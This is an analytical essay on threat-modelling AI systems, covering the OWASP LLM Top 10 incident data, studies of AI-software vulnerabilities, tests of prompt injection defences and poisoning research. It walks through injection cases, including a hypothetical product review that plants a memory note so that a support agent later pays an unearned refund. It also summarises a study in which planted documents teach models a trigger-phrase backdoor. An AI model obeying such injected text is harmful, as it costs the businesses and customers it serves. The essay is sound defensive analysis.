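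Combining two crosswalks can lead to a worse mistake. Singh and colleagues match prompt injection to CWE-77, which belongs to A05, so joining the two tables produces the claim that A05 covers prompt injection. That doesn't follow, because prompt injection only resembles CWE-77. A match in CWE also doesn't mean that the Top Ten covers a risk, because the Top Ten uses only part of MITRE's catalogue. It leaves out CWE-1427 and has no general entry for resource exhaustion, so a team could meet the Top Ten and still overlook the weaknesses in two of the four close matches.

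A close match is useful even for a risk that has no complete fix. MITRE's CWE-1427 gives software makers a common label for their mistakes. In October 2026, GitLab, whose software stores and builds other companies' code, used the label for a flaw in its AI agent. According to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2026), a logged-in user could in some circumstances insert text into the agent's instructions and cause commands to run under other users' names. GitLab fixed the flaw in three release lines, and anyone can find it by searching public records for the weakness number.

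A shop whose agent invents a returns policy has no such number to use and can only file the fault under LLM07.

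## What incident records and tests of defences show

The flaw in GitLab's agent is now a record in a public database. OWASP gathered thousands of such records to check the ranking in its 2026 LLM Top 10, and several research groups have used similar records to study what goes wrong in AI software. These records show which problems people found and reported, but testing whether a control reduces a problem requires attacking a system with and without the control.

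### The incidents behind the 2026 LLM Top 10

Earlier editions of the LLM Top 10 were based on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs. The project built classifiers to sort the records, and about six in seven (6,639) contained enough detail to be sorted.

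The practitioners' vote still counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but they gave the incidents enough weight to move an entry when the vote and the incidents differ widely.

The practitioner vote and the incident count differed most on two entries. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but by incident count alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident count, and ended up seventh.

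The weights don't fully explain why prompt injection stayed first. Suppose OWASP had averaged the two ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, so its score would be

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$$

Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If it ranked second in both, averaging the ranks would have given it a score of 2 and put it first. OWASP therefore probably averaged something other than ranks, such as scores in which prompt injection had a large lead, or adjusted for the incidents undercounting prompt injection. Either way, first place on this list mostly reflects what practitioners worry about, so it isn't a reliable measure of how often prompt injection happens.

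### Why the records contain so little prompt injection

OWASP explains the low incident count by saying that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti goes further and says the low count means the defences are working. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Steve Wilson, the list's founder, who told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.

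There are at least two other possible explanations. Victims may not notice or report attacks, and databases designed for flaws in code may file prompt injection under another name. All three would lower the number of records $N$:

$$N = A \times s \times r \times c$$

Here $A$ is the number of attempted attacks, $s$ the share that succeed, $r$ the share of successes that somebody reports, and $c$ the share of those reports that are classified as prompt injection. The invented figures below show how little we can infer about the other numbers from $N$.

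| | Attempts | Succeed | Reported | Filed as prompt injection | Records | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences, good records | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 80% | 40 | 100 |
| Weak defences, poor records | 10,000 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 40 | 2,000 |

The formula fits records of harm better than records of vulnerabilities, because researchers can report a flaw before anyone exploits it. For vulnerability records, $A$ is better understood as the number of products that researchers examine, and $s$ as the share in which they find a flaw.

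There is good evidence that public databases miss many flaws in AI software. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) looked for flaws in servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A search of CVE records found 35. Adding security advisories and issues from the projects' own pages brought the total to 53, so at least a third were missing from the CVE search. Disclosure can also be delayed. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found 68 reportable flaws by testing such servers in July 2026. He had published advisories for 19, and the other 49 were still under embargo.

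But under-reporting lowers the count for every kind of flaw, so it can explain prompt injection's low rank only if people report it less often than other flaws. The shop would probably never publish a record of an injection into its own agent, but it wouldn't publish the agent's other flaws either.

Security advisories can record prompt injection as an older type of weakness. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) studied advisories on GitHub, which have no field for whether a language model was involved. Two of the researchers read 100 advisories and labelled each with one or more entries from the 2025 LLM Top 10. They found prompt injection in 18, behind only supply chain risks (44) and excessive agency (20). Several of the 18 carried the number of an older weakness, most often command injection or cross-site scripting, so a classifier that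 relied on those numbers would have missed the prompt injection.

The same study found no misinformation, which suggests that most of OWASP's misinformation incidents came from the AI-harm database. If so, the incident ranking depends heavily on how many records OWASP took from each source. Suppose 18% of the records in a vulnerability database involve prompt injection and none involve misinformation, while in a harm database 2% involve prompt injection and 40% involve misinformation. (The harm figures are invented.) If 90% of the corpus comes from the vulnerability database, prompt injection leads by 16.4% to 4%. If 30% does, misinformation leads by 28% to 6.8%.

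The low incident count is poor evidence of strong defences. Careful reading of one database found plenty of prompt injection, and the choice of databases could explain much of the remaining shortfall. Strong defences may well still prevent some incidents.

Better data could separate the explanations:

- To measure how often attacks succeed, companies would have to log attempted injections as well as successful ones. If OWASP is right, agents with few defences should suffer many more successes per attempt than agents with good ones.
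- To measure under-reporting, auditors could examine a random sample of deployed agents and compare what they find with what the owners had reported.
- To measure misfiling, two people could reread a random sample of OWASP's 6,639 incidents and ask whether a language model carried the attack.

The last check would take the least work, and it would also test OWASP's classifiers. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar check of MIT's own tracker, comparing a language model's ratings of ten incident reports with a consensus of human experts. Ten reports are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to estimate an error rate.

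### How much of the recorded trouble is conventional

The share of recorded flaws that are ordinary software faults matters to an organisation that relies on the Top Ten as a floor, but that share depends on what a study counts.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines what developers of AI projects discuss in public. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker needs the language model to exploit a flaw. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) collects published flaws in software for the Model Context Protocol.

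| Study | Sample | How the researchers sorted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 753 posts from Hugging Face and GitHub | One author coded the posts, and a second reviewed the codes | 84% of issues concern software or outside tools |
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components | Five researchers traced how each exploit works | 98.6% can be exploited without a language model |
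| Shifat and colleagues | 100 GitHub advisories | Two authors labelled each one independently | No new kind of code weakness; 18 involve prompt injection |
| He and colleagues | 24 vulnerabilities, to February 2026 | The authors labelled type, component and cause | 67% are command injection, path traversal or remote code execution |

All four studies find that conventional faults dominate, but the percentages measure different things and shouldn't be averaged.

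**Developer discussions.** Nguyen and colleagues started from projects linked to popular models on Hugging Face and used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 posts about security. They read a random sample and removed the false positives, which left 753 posts. In these they counted 945 issues with systems and software, 339 with external tools, 164 with models and 77 with data.

The software group includes 325 reports of incompatible components, such as a model file that crashes the program. Many security engineers would call these ordinary bugs, but excluding them only lowers the share for software and tools from 84% to 80%. The sample's age is a more serious limitation. The researchers selected the models in January 2025, so the sample provides little evidence about the agents that companies have deployed since.

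Ma and colleagues searched three vulnerability databases for the names of 230 components taken from a bug bounty programme for AI software. Of the 2,888 flaws they found, 2,772 had nothing to do with language models. Another 75 affected systems built around language models, but an attacker could exploit them without involving the model, for example by getting the program to load a malicious file. Exploiting the other 41 required involving the model.

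Those 41 are 1.4% of all the flaws, but 35% of the 116 that concern language-model systems. Either figure can be quoted selectively, to play down attacks on models or to sell AI security tools. The 35% figure is more relevant to the shop's support agent, although the count may be too low because it excludes cases with too little evidence.

Even flaws that need a model often involve a familiar weakness. In 20 of the 41 cases, the application ran model-generated code or expressions, and in another seven it ran a database query the model wrote. Some engineers who would never execute text from a stranger apparently didn't treat a model's output as untrusted too.

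He and colleagues searched CVE records for "MCP", short for Model Context Protocol, and got 119 results, many about unrelated things with the same initials, such as computer chips. They kept 24, of which seven were command injection, five were path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) and four were remote code execution. In 18 of the 24, the software had failed to check its input properly.

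One example is Anthropic's server for git, a tool for managing versions of code. Before December 2025, the server passed a caller's arguments to git commands without making them safe. An attacker could exploit this directly, or plant an instruction that made a language model supply the harmful argument. The database records both cases as command injection, and the same fix stops both. A company that had followed the Top Ten's advice on injection would have limited what a fooled model could do here, even without an AI overlay.

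The sample of twenty-four is small and contains only flaws that were already published. Padilla's tests usefully supplement it because he looked for flaws in running servers. He found 640 servers on the public internet and tested 414 with a tool he had written. The 68 flaws he found included SQL injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery, all of which the Top Ten covers, as well as prompt template injection, which lets an attacker override a model's instructions.

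He also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a common system for controlling access. Some of these servers may use another login system or be meant for public use, so this isn't a count of vulnerabilities. The 687 tools that offered to run system commands without access controls are more worrying. Of the servers he confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, and this turnover makes it hard for a company to threat-model the tools it uses.

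### What vulnerability databases leave out

These studies support keeping the OWASP Top Ten as a security floor. The databases have no way to record many attacks on models, so the studies don't show that such attacks are a small part of the risk.

The fraud classifier, like the shop's agent, is not a distributed product, so its faults would probably never get a vulnerability record. If a fraudster finds a payment that scores low, the company loses money, but there is no faulty version to report. There is also no faulty version to report if someone copies the model or infers who was in its training data, and the company may never learn that either happened.

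Developer discussions are less formal, so they should include more of these cases. Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions were linked to a CVE number. That gap overstates how many vulnerabilities the formal databases miss, since many discussions were about crashes, but it shows how selective those databases are.

Even the discussions contain little about systems like the fraud classifier. Nguyen and colleagues found that projects using tabular data (rows of figures, such as payment details) rarely had posts about security. One such project, active since 2022, had a single discussion on Hugging Face, about an outdated package. The researchers note that these projects may be less exposed, or their problems may be reported less often. Fraud models are also valuable and mostly private, so open-source projects are a poor place to look for attacks on them.

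The vulnerability databases also tend to record problems with a clear fix. They are least likely to record problems where no single line of code is wrong, such as a confident false statement of policy. These are the problems on which the 2026 LLM Top 10 adds most to the security floor.

### Testing the software around the model

Tests that demonstrate coverage are fairly easy to build for conventional repairs. For each of the 116 flaws in their dataset, Ma and colleagues ran an attack on the vulnerable version of the software and then on the repaired one. They also wrote variants of the attacks, which brought the total to 429 security tests, and 411 other tests to check that the software still worked.

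When an attack depended on a language model's answer, the tests replayed a fixed answer so that each run gave the same result. They therefore show that the surrounding software can handle a fooled model, which OWASP now advises developers to aim for, but they don't measure how easily somebody can fool the model.

The researchers kept an attack variant only if the officially repaired version blocked it, because they needed reliable tests for judging new repairs. They would have discarded any attack that got past the official repair, so the tests are well suited to comparing new repairs with the official one but can't show how good the official one is.

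The tests of normal function matter just as much as the security tests, because a patch that refused every refund would stop fraudulent refunds but also block legitimate ones. Ma and colleagues had AI agents attempt to repair the flaws, and on average 72.3% of the resulting patches passed only the security tests or only the functional ones.

There are far fewer fixes to test for models than for software. Nguyen and colleagues counted 658 solutions in discussions of software and tools, about one for every two issues. For models and data, they counted 39 solutions for 241 issues, about one for every six. The comparison is rough because a software fix can solve a problem with a model. Many of the solutions were only suggestions, and the study did not test whether they worked. In one discussion, developers reported that a published detector for prompt injection was easy to bypass.

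### Prompt injection and the adaptive attacker

Published tests of prompt injection defences can give very different results for the same system, mainly because they use different kinds of attacker. A fixed attacker uses a list of attacks that somebody wrote before seeing the system. An adaptive attacker studies the system and its defences, and keeps changing the attack until it works. Anyone who attacks the shop for money will probably be adaptive.

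The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, compared existing attacks with new ones in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). It tested an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings in which an agent carries out tasks and comes across planted instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, a result that alone would have made the agent look fairly safe to a buyer. The strongest attack that testers developed for this model succeeded in 81%.

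Persistence also helps. When the institute repeated its attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Developers publish similar figures. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025), Anthropic reported tests of an agent that operates a web browser, using 123 test cases. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new safety measures and in 11.2% with them. The measures clearly helped in this direct comparison, but about one attack in nine still succeeded.

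Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reports how success depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten it was 33.6%, and with a hundred it was 63.0%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would be

$$1 - 0.953^{10} \approx 38\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.953^{100} \approx 99\%$$

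The real figures are lower, so some targets seem to resist repeated attempts while others fail quickly. The earlier calculation for a filter that stops 99% of emails assumed that attempts were independent, so it is probably too pessimistic. Even so, a company that reports only the single-attempt figure makes its agent look much safer than it would be against someone who can send a hundred emails.

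The broadest test of defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own safety rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

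This counts against any overlay that recommends a filter or a specially trained model as a sufficient defence. Testing such a control against a fixed list of attacks shows only that it stops those attacks. The control can still be worth having, since it stops careless attackers and makes others work harder.

These results also bear on OWASP's explanation for the low number of incidents. Defences that often fail against determined attackers can keep the number low only while few such attackers try, or while other controls limit the damage. The tests don't settle the matter, because they are from 2025 and newer models may resist attacks better.

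Controls that limit what a fooled model can do have done better, with some loss of usefulness. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a short program before the system reads any outside text. The outside text can fill in values, but it can't add steps to the program, and fixed rules control where private data may go. In AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

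This is about as close as an agent has come to the protection that placeholders give a database query. The guarantee covers the agent's actions and the movement of data, but not the wording of its replies.

CaMeL also depends on a trusted user request, which the shop's agent often lacks. A customer's email is both the request and the untrusted text, so the program would include a refund if the sender asked for one. The shop would still need its ownership check and its limit on refunds.

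### Poisoning and the untested controls

The best-known recent test of poisoning measured an attack, not a defence. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest.

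A control that limits the percentage of suspicious data may therefore offer little protection. Even a limit of one document in a million allows 250 planted documents in a collection of 250 million. The experiment used a harmless backdoor, and the result may not hold for more complicated behaviour or much larger models.

The payment company also cannot assume that the experiment's result applies to a fraud classifier, which is a different kind of model with different data. Under the overlays, the company should check its training data, but neither the overlays nor the experiment shows how much any particular check would help.

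The company could test this itself by taking a copy of last month's payments whose true labels it now knows, adding 200 false fraud reports, and retraining the classifier once with its proposed check and once without. The difference in wrongly blocked payments would measure the check's effect against those 200 reports. For a fairer test, it should then tell a colleague how the check works and ask for 200 more false reports designed to get past it.

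## How practitioners judge whether floor and overlay are enough

The payment company's test would measure how many honest payments the company blocks because of a batch of false reports, but somebody still has to decide whether that number is low enough. This is the last of the four threat-modelling questions, whether the team did a good enough job. The available interviews suggest that teams often answer it informally.

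### When teams stop looking

For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners from seven large organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and transport. The organisations generally had no strict criteria for when an analysis was finished. A session usually ended when nobody could think of another threat or when the team had gone through every part of the system.

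Follow-up was informal too. Participants agreed that teams should repeat the analysis as a system changes, but most analyses happened only once. Development teams usually decided whether to act on the results, and later penetration tests tended to find the problems they had left unfixed. In one case, though, a threat model made while buying a product later prevented a ransomware attack.

The interviews took place in 2022 and early 2023 and were not about AI. Running out of ideas is an even weaker reason to stop with AI systems, because the ideas depend on what the people in the room know, and many people who build models know little about attacks on them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviews the research on this. In a study by Boenisch and colleagues, almost two thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important,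 but 24% had heard of none of the attacks the researchers mentioned, including evasion and poisoning.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that that study had 72 participants. It also cites Kumar and colleagues, who conducted interviews at 28 organisations and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Both studies predate the spread of language-model agents, so more practitioners may now have heard of prompt injection. That would help the shop more than the payment company.

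### How many threats a structured method finds

A structured method is supposed to make the result depend less on who takes part. The best known is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for ordinary software. The team draws a diagram of the system's components and data flows, then checks each element for up to six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (a user can deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

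Researchers judge such methods by two measures. Precision is the share of reported threats that are real, and recall is the share of real threats that the team reported:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct threats}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect threats}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct threats}}{\text{correct} + \text{missed threats}}$$

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured the precision and recall of 41 master's students, working in ten teams, who analysed a newspaper publisher's online system. The average team found 21 correct threats, reported five incorrect ones and missed 39. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36.

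Teams varied widely around the averages. One found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams spent an average of 25 hours on the task, but those that spent longer did not find more threats. The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, which is a problem for any team that stops when it feels finished.

Even the low recall figure can overstate how many of a system's threats teams found, because the researchers counted a threat as missed only if it was in STRIDE's catalogue and applied to the system. A team could therefore analyse the fraud classifier and achieve perfect recall without ever considering false fraud reports.

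Professionals may do better than students, but there is less evidence on what they miss, because counting missed threats requires a complete list to compare with. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) measured productivity and precision but not recall. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last, but fewer medium and low-priority ones, so a longer list of threats is not necessarily better.

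### Methods made for AI systems

Newer methods add AI to the diagram or to the catalogue of threats. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three of these methods on a real system at a small or medium-sized company. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports, so it is exposed to strangers' text much as the support agent is.

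The researchers applied the methods themselves and compared the results with the 2025 LLM Top 10. One of its ten categories, on vector databases, did not apply. The table shows whether each method raised at least one threat in each of the other nine.

| Category in the 2025 LLM Top 10 | AIaaS framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
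| Data and Model Poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded Consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply Chain, Improper Output Handling, Excessive Agency, System Prompt Leakage, Misinformation | No | No | No |

A team using all three methods would have found no more categories than one using ADMIn alone. The five missing categories mostly concern the software around the model: where a component came from, what happens to the output, and what an agent may do. Three of them (output handling, agency and exposed prompts) have some of the most testable controls in OWASP's list, so a team that relied on one of these methods could have missed the threats it was best able to fix.

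This is a good reason to check a finished threat model against an overlay, but not to replace the threat model with one. The comparison used OWASP's list as the answer key, so the list itself would have scored nine out of nine. The study also covered only one system, and the researchers left out doubtful matches, which may have lowered the scores.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software tool. One participant said of data leaking through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". None of the seven had applied the methods, so their ratings are first impressions.

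### The case for adding to what exists

Those developers said they would use such a method if it came with templates, a short training session and a connection to their ticketing system. The Dutch practitioners also thought threat modelling should be part of a team's normal workflow. An additive framework suits both groups because a company that already has penetration tests, audits and a system for tracking faults can start using them for AI threats without hiring a second team.

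A separate process would take time from people who are already busy. Security teams in the Dutch study could not support every development team, and some were still working through a backlog of live, high-risk applications. Conventional faults also dominate the recorded vulnerabilities in AI software, so a company would need the floor even if it had a perfect method for handling attacks on models.

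The alternative also adds to older methods. The AIaaS framework applies STRIDE's categories to assets such as data and models, and ThreatFinderAI adds prompts and pre-trained models to an ordinary data-flow diagram.

Appel reports, however, that people who do not distinguish machine-learning security from general IT security can overestimate the protection that established measures provide. For example, an auditor who finds encryption and strict access controls on the payment company's training-data store may overlook the false fraud reports.

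The existing process may also be little used. Appel proposes adding a security section to model cards and datasheets, the standard descriptions of models and datasets. But she cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and under 20% of the cards had a completed section on risks and limitations. A new section would help only if somebody filled it in. The practical argument for adding to an existing process is therefore convincing for a company whose process works, but weak for one that doesn't follow its process.

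### Gaps between lists, ticked boxes and old editions

An attack can span several categories without being caught by the test for any of them. Suppose a customer posts a product review that tells the agent to save the note "this customer's refunds need no questions" to his record. He then asks the agent about the product, which brings his review into the prompt, and the agent saves the note. The next week he asks for a $45 refund on an order he wants to keep.

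Tests of retrieval, memory and the refund tool all pass, even though the shop has paid a refund for goods that nobody returned. In the retrieval test, the review is public and the agent may read it. In the memory test, the note is in the right customer's record. In the refund test, the order belongs to the customer and the amount is under the 50-dollar limit.

Defenders of additive frameworks can reply that a list was never meant to replace the threat model. A team that follows the review through its own diagram can see where it ends up and require a warehouse scan of the returned parcel before any refund. This answers the objection if somebody is responsible for the whole diagram, but not if one team has the web list, another has the AI list, and each assumes the other has dealt with refunds. A participant in the Dutch study considered that kind of assumption a bigger problem than inconsistent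 diagrams.

Another objection is that people take a completed checklist as proof of security. Verreydt and colleagues heard this repeatedly from practitioners, who feared that compulsory threat modelling would become box-ticking. One practitioner had noticed in training that teams given worked examples tended to repeat them and overlook other threats. A list of ten risks could narrow a team's attention in the same way.

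Dropping the lists would not help people who have never heard of evasion, though, and the Dutch organisations' voluntary approach left follow-up to each team's priorities. A better remedy is to require a test record before anyone ticks a box. The box for the refund limit, for example, would stay empty until it contained the test date, the tester's name, and the result of asking for 51 dollars.

Lists also go out of date. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues published their comparison in July 2026, and OWASP replaced the list they used in early August. Every framework has this problem, but an additive one at least lets a company replace the AI part without redoing the floor. Frequent replacement still takes work. OWASP's *Whitepapers/Guides* page shows ten publications on generative AI and agents, one of which begins a twelve-part playbook on data security. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP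 project behind them, has acknowledged the "cognitive tax" of so much guidance. A small company should probably pick one edition, record which one, and set a date for looking at the next.

### OWASP's maturity framework for agents

Sotiropoulos made the remark at the launch of a tool meant to reduce that burden. In June 2026 OWASP published the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model as part of a report on securing and governing agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), a company using the model places each of its agents on one scale and its own governance on another, then checks whether the two match.

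| Deployment tier | What the company is using |
|---|---|
| AT0 | AI tools that staff adopted without approval |
| AT1 | An assistant that a vendor controls completely |
| AT2 | A vendor's AI platform with the company's data, unable to run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | An agent that staff configured without programming, acting on real data |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code |
| AT5 | An agent that the company built and whose identity, tools and boundaries it controls |

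Governance runs from Level 0, where nobody has recognised that agents pose distinct risks, to Level 3, where a company monitors agents continuously and has a switch to pause them. At Level 2, a company has formal policies, a named owner, logs, and human involvement in high-impact decisions, but monitors only periodically.

If governance falls short, the company can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions until its existing controls suffice. Ariel Fogel, one of the report's leaders, warned companies not to operate in the "red cells", the combinations where deployment is ahead of governance. The framework's most useful feature is that it treats reducing permissions as a normal outcome, because many companies that can't build real-time monitoring this year can remove an agent's access to a tool today.

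The deployment scale is a rough guide to danger. The shop's support agent is at AT5 because the shop built it. If the shop removed the refund tool and had the agent only draft replies, the agent would be far less dangerous but still fit the description of AT5. The team therefore has to look at the agent's permissions as well as its tier.

Saleme, in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, criticises the model's other scale. Two companies can both claim Level 3 even if one relies on its own staff's assessment and the other on outsiders who attacked its agents and published the results. He argues that the model "grades the claim and not the control", and proposes a third scale for the kind of evidence behind each claim.

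His example comes from systems in which agents make payments. A tester who sees an interface reject a bad request learns how that interface treats the request, but hasn't observed whether the system enforces a spending limit when money moves. The shop could make the same mistake by testing whether the agent refuses a 500-dollar refund without checking what the payment system does if the request reaches it another way. Saleme's post is one practitioner's opinion, but auditors already make a similar distinction. As he points out, a SOC 2 Type I report describes the design of a company's controls, while a Type II report tests whether they operated over a period.

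### Rules in three sectors

For some companies, rules determine what counts as evidence of adequate security. US rules for medical devices, defence contracts and finance each start from general security requirements and add something for AI, but they differ considerably in what evidence is acceptable.

Since 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasonable assurance that their devices are secure, a list of software components, and a plan for handling vulnerabilities. In its June 2025 cybersecurity guidance, the FDA recommends a threat model, penetration tests, and tests of whether the measures against each threat work. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices adds data poisoning, evasion and model theft to the threats. Together, these documents come closest to requiring makers to demonstrate coverage. But guidance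 is not binding, and neither document sets a general pass mark, such as a maximum success rate for evasion.

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it buys. Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. At Level 2 of that scheme, a contractor must meet 110 general security requirements, and either the contractor or an accredited outsider assesses whether it does, depending on the contract. The act names risks such as data poisoning and tampering, but the department decides what a contractor must do about them and how to prove it.

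**Finance.** New York's Department of Financial Services requires the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to run a cybersecurity programme under a regulation known as Part 500. Its October 2024 letter on AI explains how the regulation applies and adds no new requirements. The letter deals mainly with criminals' use of AI, the theft of personal data and dependence on suppliers, so it would give the payment company little help with false fraud reports. Firms show compliance through an annual certification signed by the chief executive and the head of security, who need records to support it. Both signers therefore have a strong reason to ask questions, but they can sign without anyone having tested the model by attacking it.

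A company subject to any of these rules should check the current text, since the FDA's AI guidance was a draft and the defence act left the details for later. In all three sectors, a company could satisfy the general requirements and still have to decide for itself how much evasion or poisoning to tolerate.

### A decision procedure

That decision is easier to defend if the company makes it in a fixed order:

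1. Prove the floor with tests of the system, and repair whatever fails.
2. List the residual threats.
3. Choose an overlay for the type of system.
4. Test the overlay's controls against limits set beforehand.
5. For each threat that remains, accept the risk, reduce the system's authority, or do not deploy.

Whoever would answer for the loss should set the limits, and has to do so before the tests, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to match the result. For the support agent, that person is probably the manager whose budget pays for refunds, not the developer who built the refund tool.

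The kind of control determines how much testing is enough. A refund limit in the payment code behaves the same way every time, so a few requests on either side of the limit and a look at the code will do. A filter for hidden instructions behaves less predictably. If testers make $n$ independent attempts and none succeeds, the success rate $p$ could still be as high as the value at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

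$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 failed attacks, the shop can claim only that fewer than about 1% of such attacks succeed. Ten in a thousand hostile emails might still succeed, and attackers who adapt to the filter would succeed more often than the testers' attacks. If even one success would be unacceptable, the shop can't rely on the filter.

### The decision for the support agent

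The team first tests the floor against the agent's five conventional threats. It requests another customer's order, replays an old session, looks for the database console from outside the network, gets the model to write a harmless script, and tries to install an altered package. If the console is open, the team closes it before discussing prompt injection, because an attacker who can read the database doesn't need to use prompt injection.

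Seven residual threats remain. Because the agent uses tools and memory, the overlay is the LLM Top 10 together with the Agentic Top 10. The decisions might look like this:

| Residual threat | Decision |
|---|---|
| 6. Refund ordered by text hidden in an email | Reduce authority: no refunds by email; customers log in first |
| 7. Refund tool with more authority than the user | Fix: the tool runs with the customer's permissions and pays only the original card |
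| 8. Planted document in the retrieval store | Reduce authority: no refund tool after the agent reads a review; accept some bad product advice |
| 9. Extraction of hidden context | Fix the secrets; accept that customers may learn the refund limit |
| 10. Confident false statement of policy | Accept: show the official policy beside the reply and honour small mistakes |
| 11. Runaway token cost | Fix: a spending cap per task |
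| 12. Injected instruction kept in memory | Do not deploy free-text notes; store only fixed fields, such as preferred language |

"Do not deploy" applies here to one feature, the free-text notes. The shop loses some convenience without them, but the agent can still answer customers. Removing the notes also removes the step that carried the product review attack into the following week.

The shop also needs a limit on total losses, since somebody may find a route that the team missed. If the agent can refund at most 2,000 dollars a day without an employee's approval, it can lose no more than that in unapproved refunds each day, even if it obeys every hostile instruction. An attacker could use up the allowance early in the day and make honest customers wait for an employee. But the manager can compare a 2,000-dollar loss and a slow day with what the agent saves, which is much easier than deciding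 whether the model is secure.

If the shop cannot enforce these limits outside the model, it should not give the agent a refund tool. It could still use the agent to draft replies for employees to check and send.

### The decision for the fraud classifier

The classifier's floor covers four threats, and the team tests each one. It tries to enter the training store with only a password, substitutes a package in the training pipeline, and disconnects the scoring service to see whether payments still go through. It also changes a few labels without warning and waits to see if anyone responds before the next weekly retraining.

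For the four residual threats, the team uses NIST's outline for predictive AI and ETSI's provisions on checking training data. Neither prescribes a full control for any of the four, so the team has to decide which attacks to work on.

The risk-ranking method of Shapira and colleagues can help, because the owner completes its questionnaire for one type of attacker at a time. The software then uses success rates from published research to rank the attacks separately for the card thief, the dishonest shop and the customer who files false reports. The ranking reflects the biases of that research, which Appel says concentrates on evasion although practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. The company should therefore use the ranking to decide which tests to run first, but still run all of them.

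To limit the influence of false fraud reports, the company no longer deploys each week's model automatically. The new model must first do at least as well as the old one on a set of payments whose labels employees have verified. A campaign of false reports against one small shop might not affect the overall result, so the company also looks for shops whose share of blocked payments has suddenly risen. It accepts that subtler campaigns may get through.

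**Shaped transactions.** The company requires the phone code for large payments and accepts some evasion on smaller ones. Thieves would still use stolen cards if the company didn't deploy the classifier, so the classifier should be compared with the company's fixed rules. Suppose those rules let through 100,000 dollars of fraud a month, and the classifier lets through 60,000, rising to 80,000 when testers try to evade it. The classifier is then still worth deploying if it doesn't block many more honest customers. If the tested figure were 120,000 dollars, the company would do better to keep the rules, or to use the classifier only to choose payments for an employee to review.

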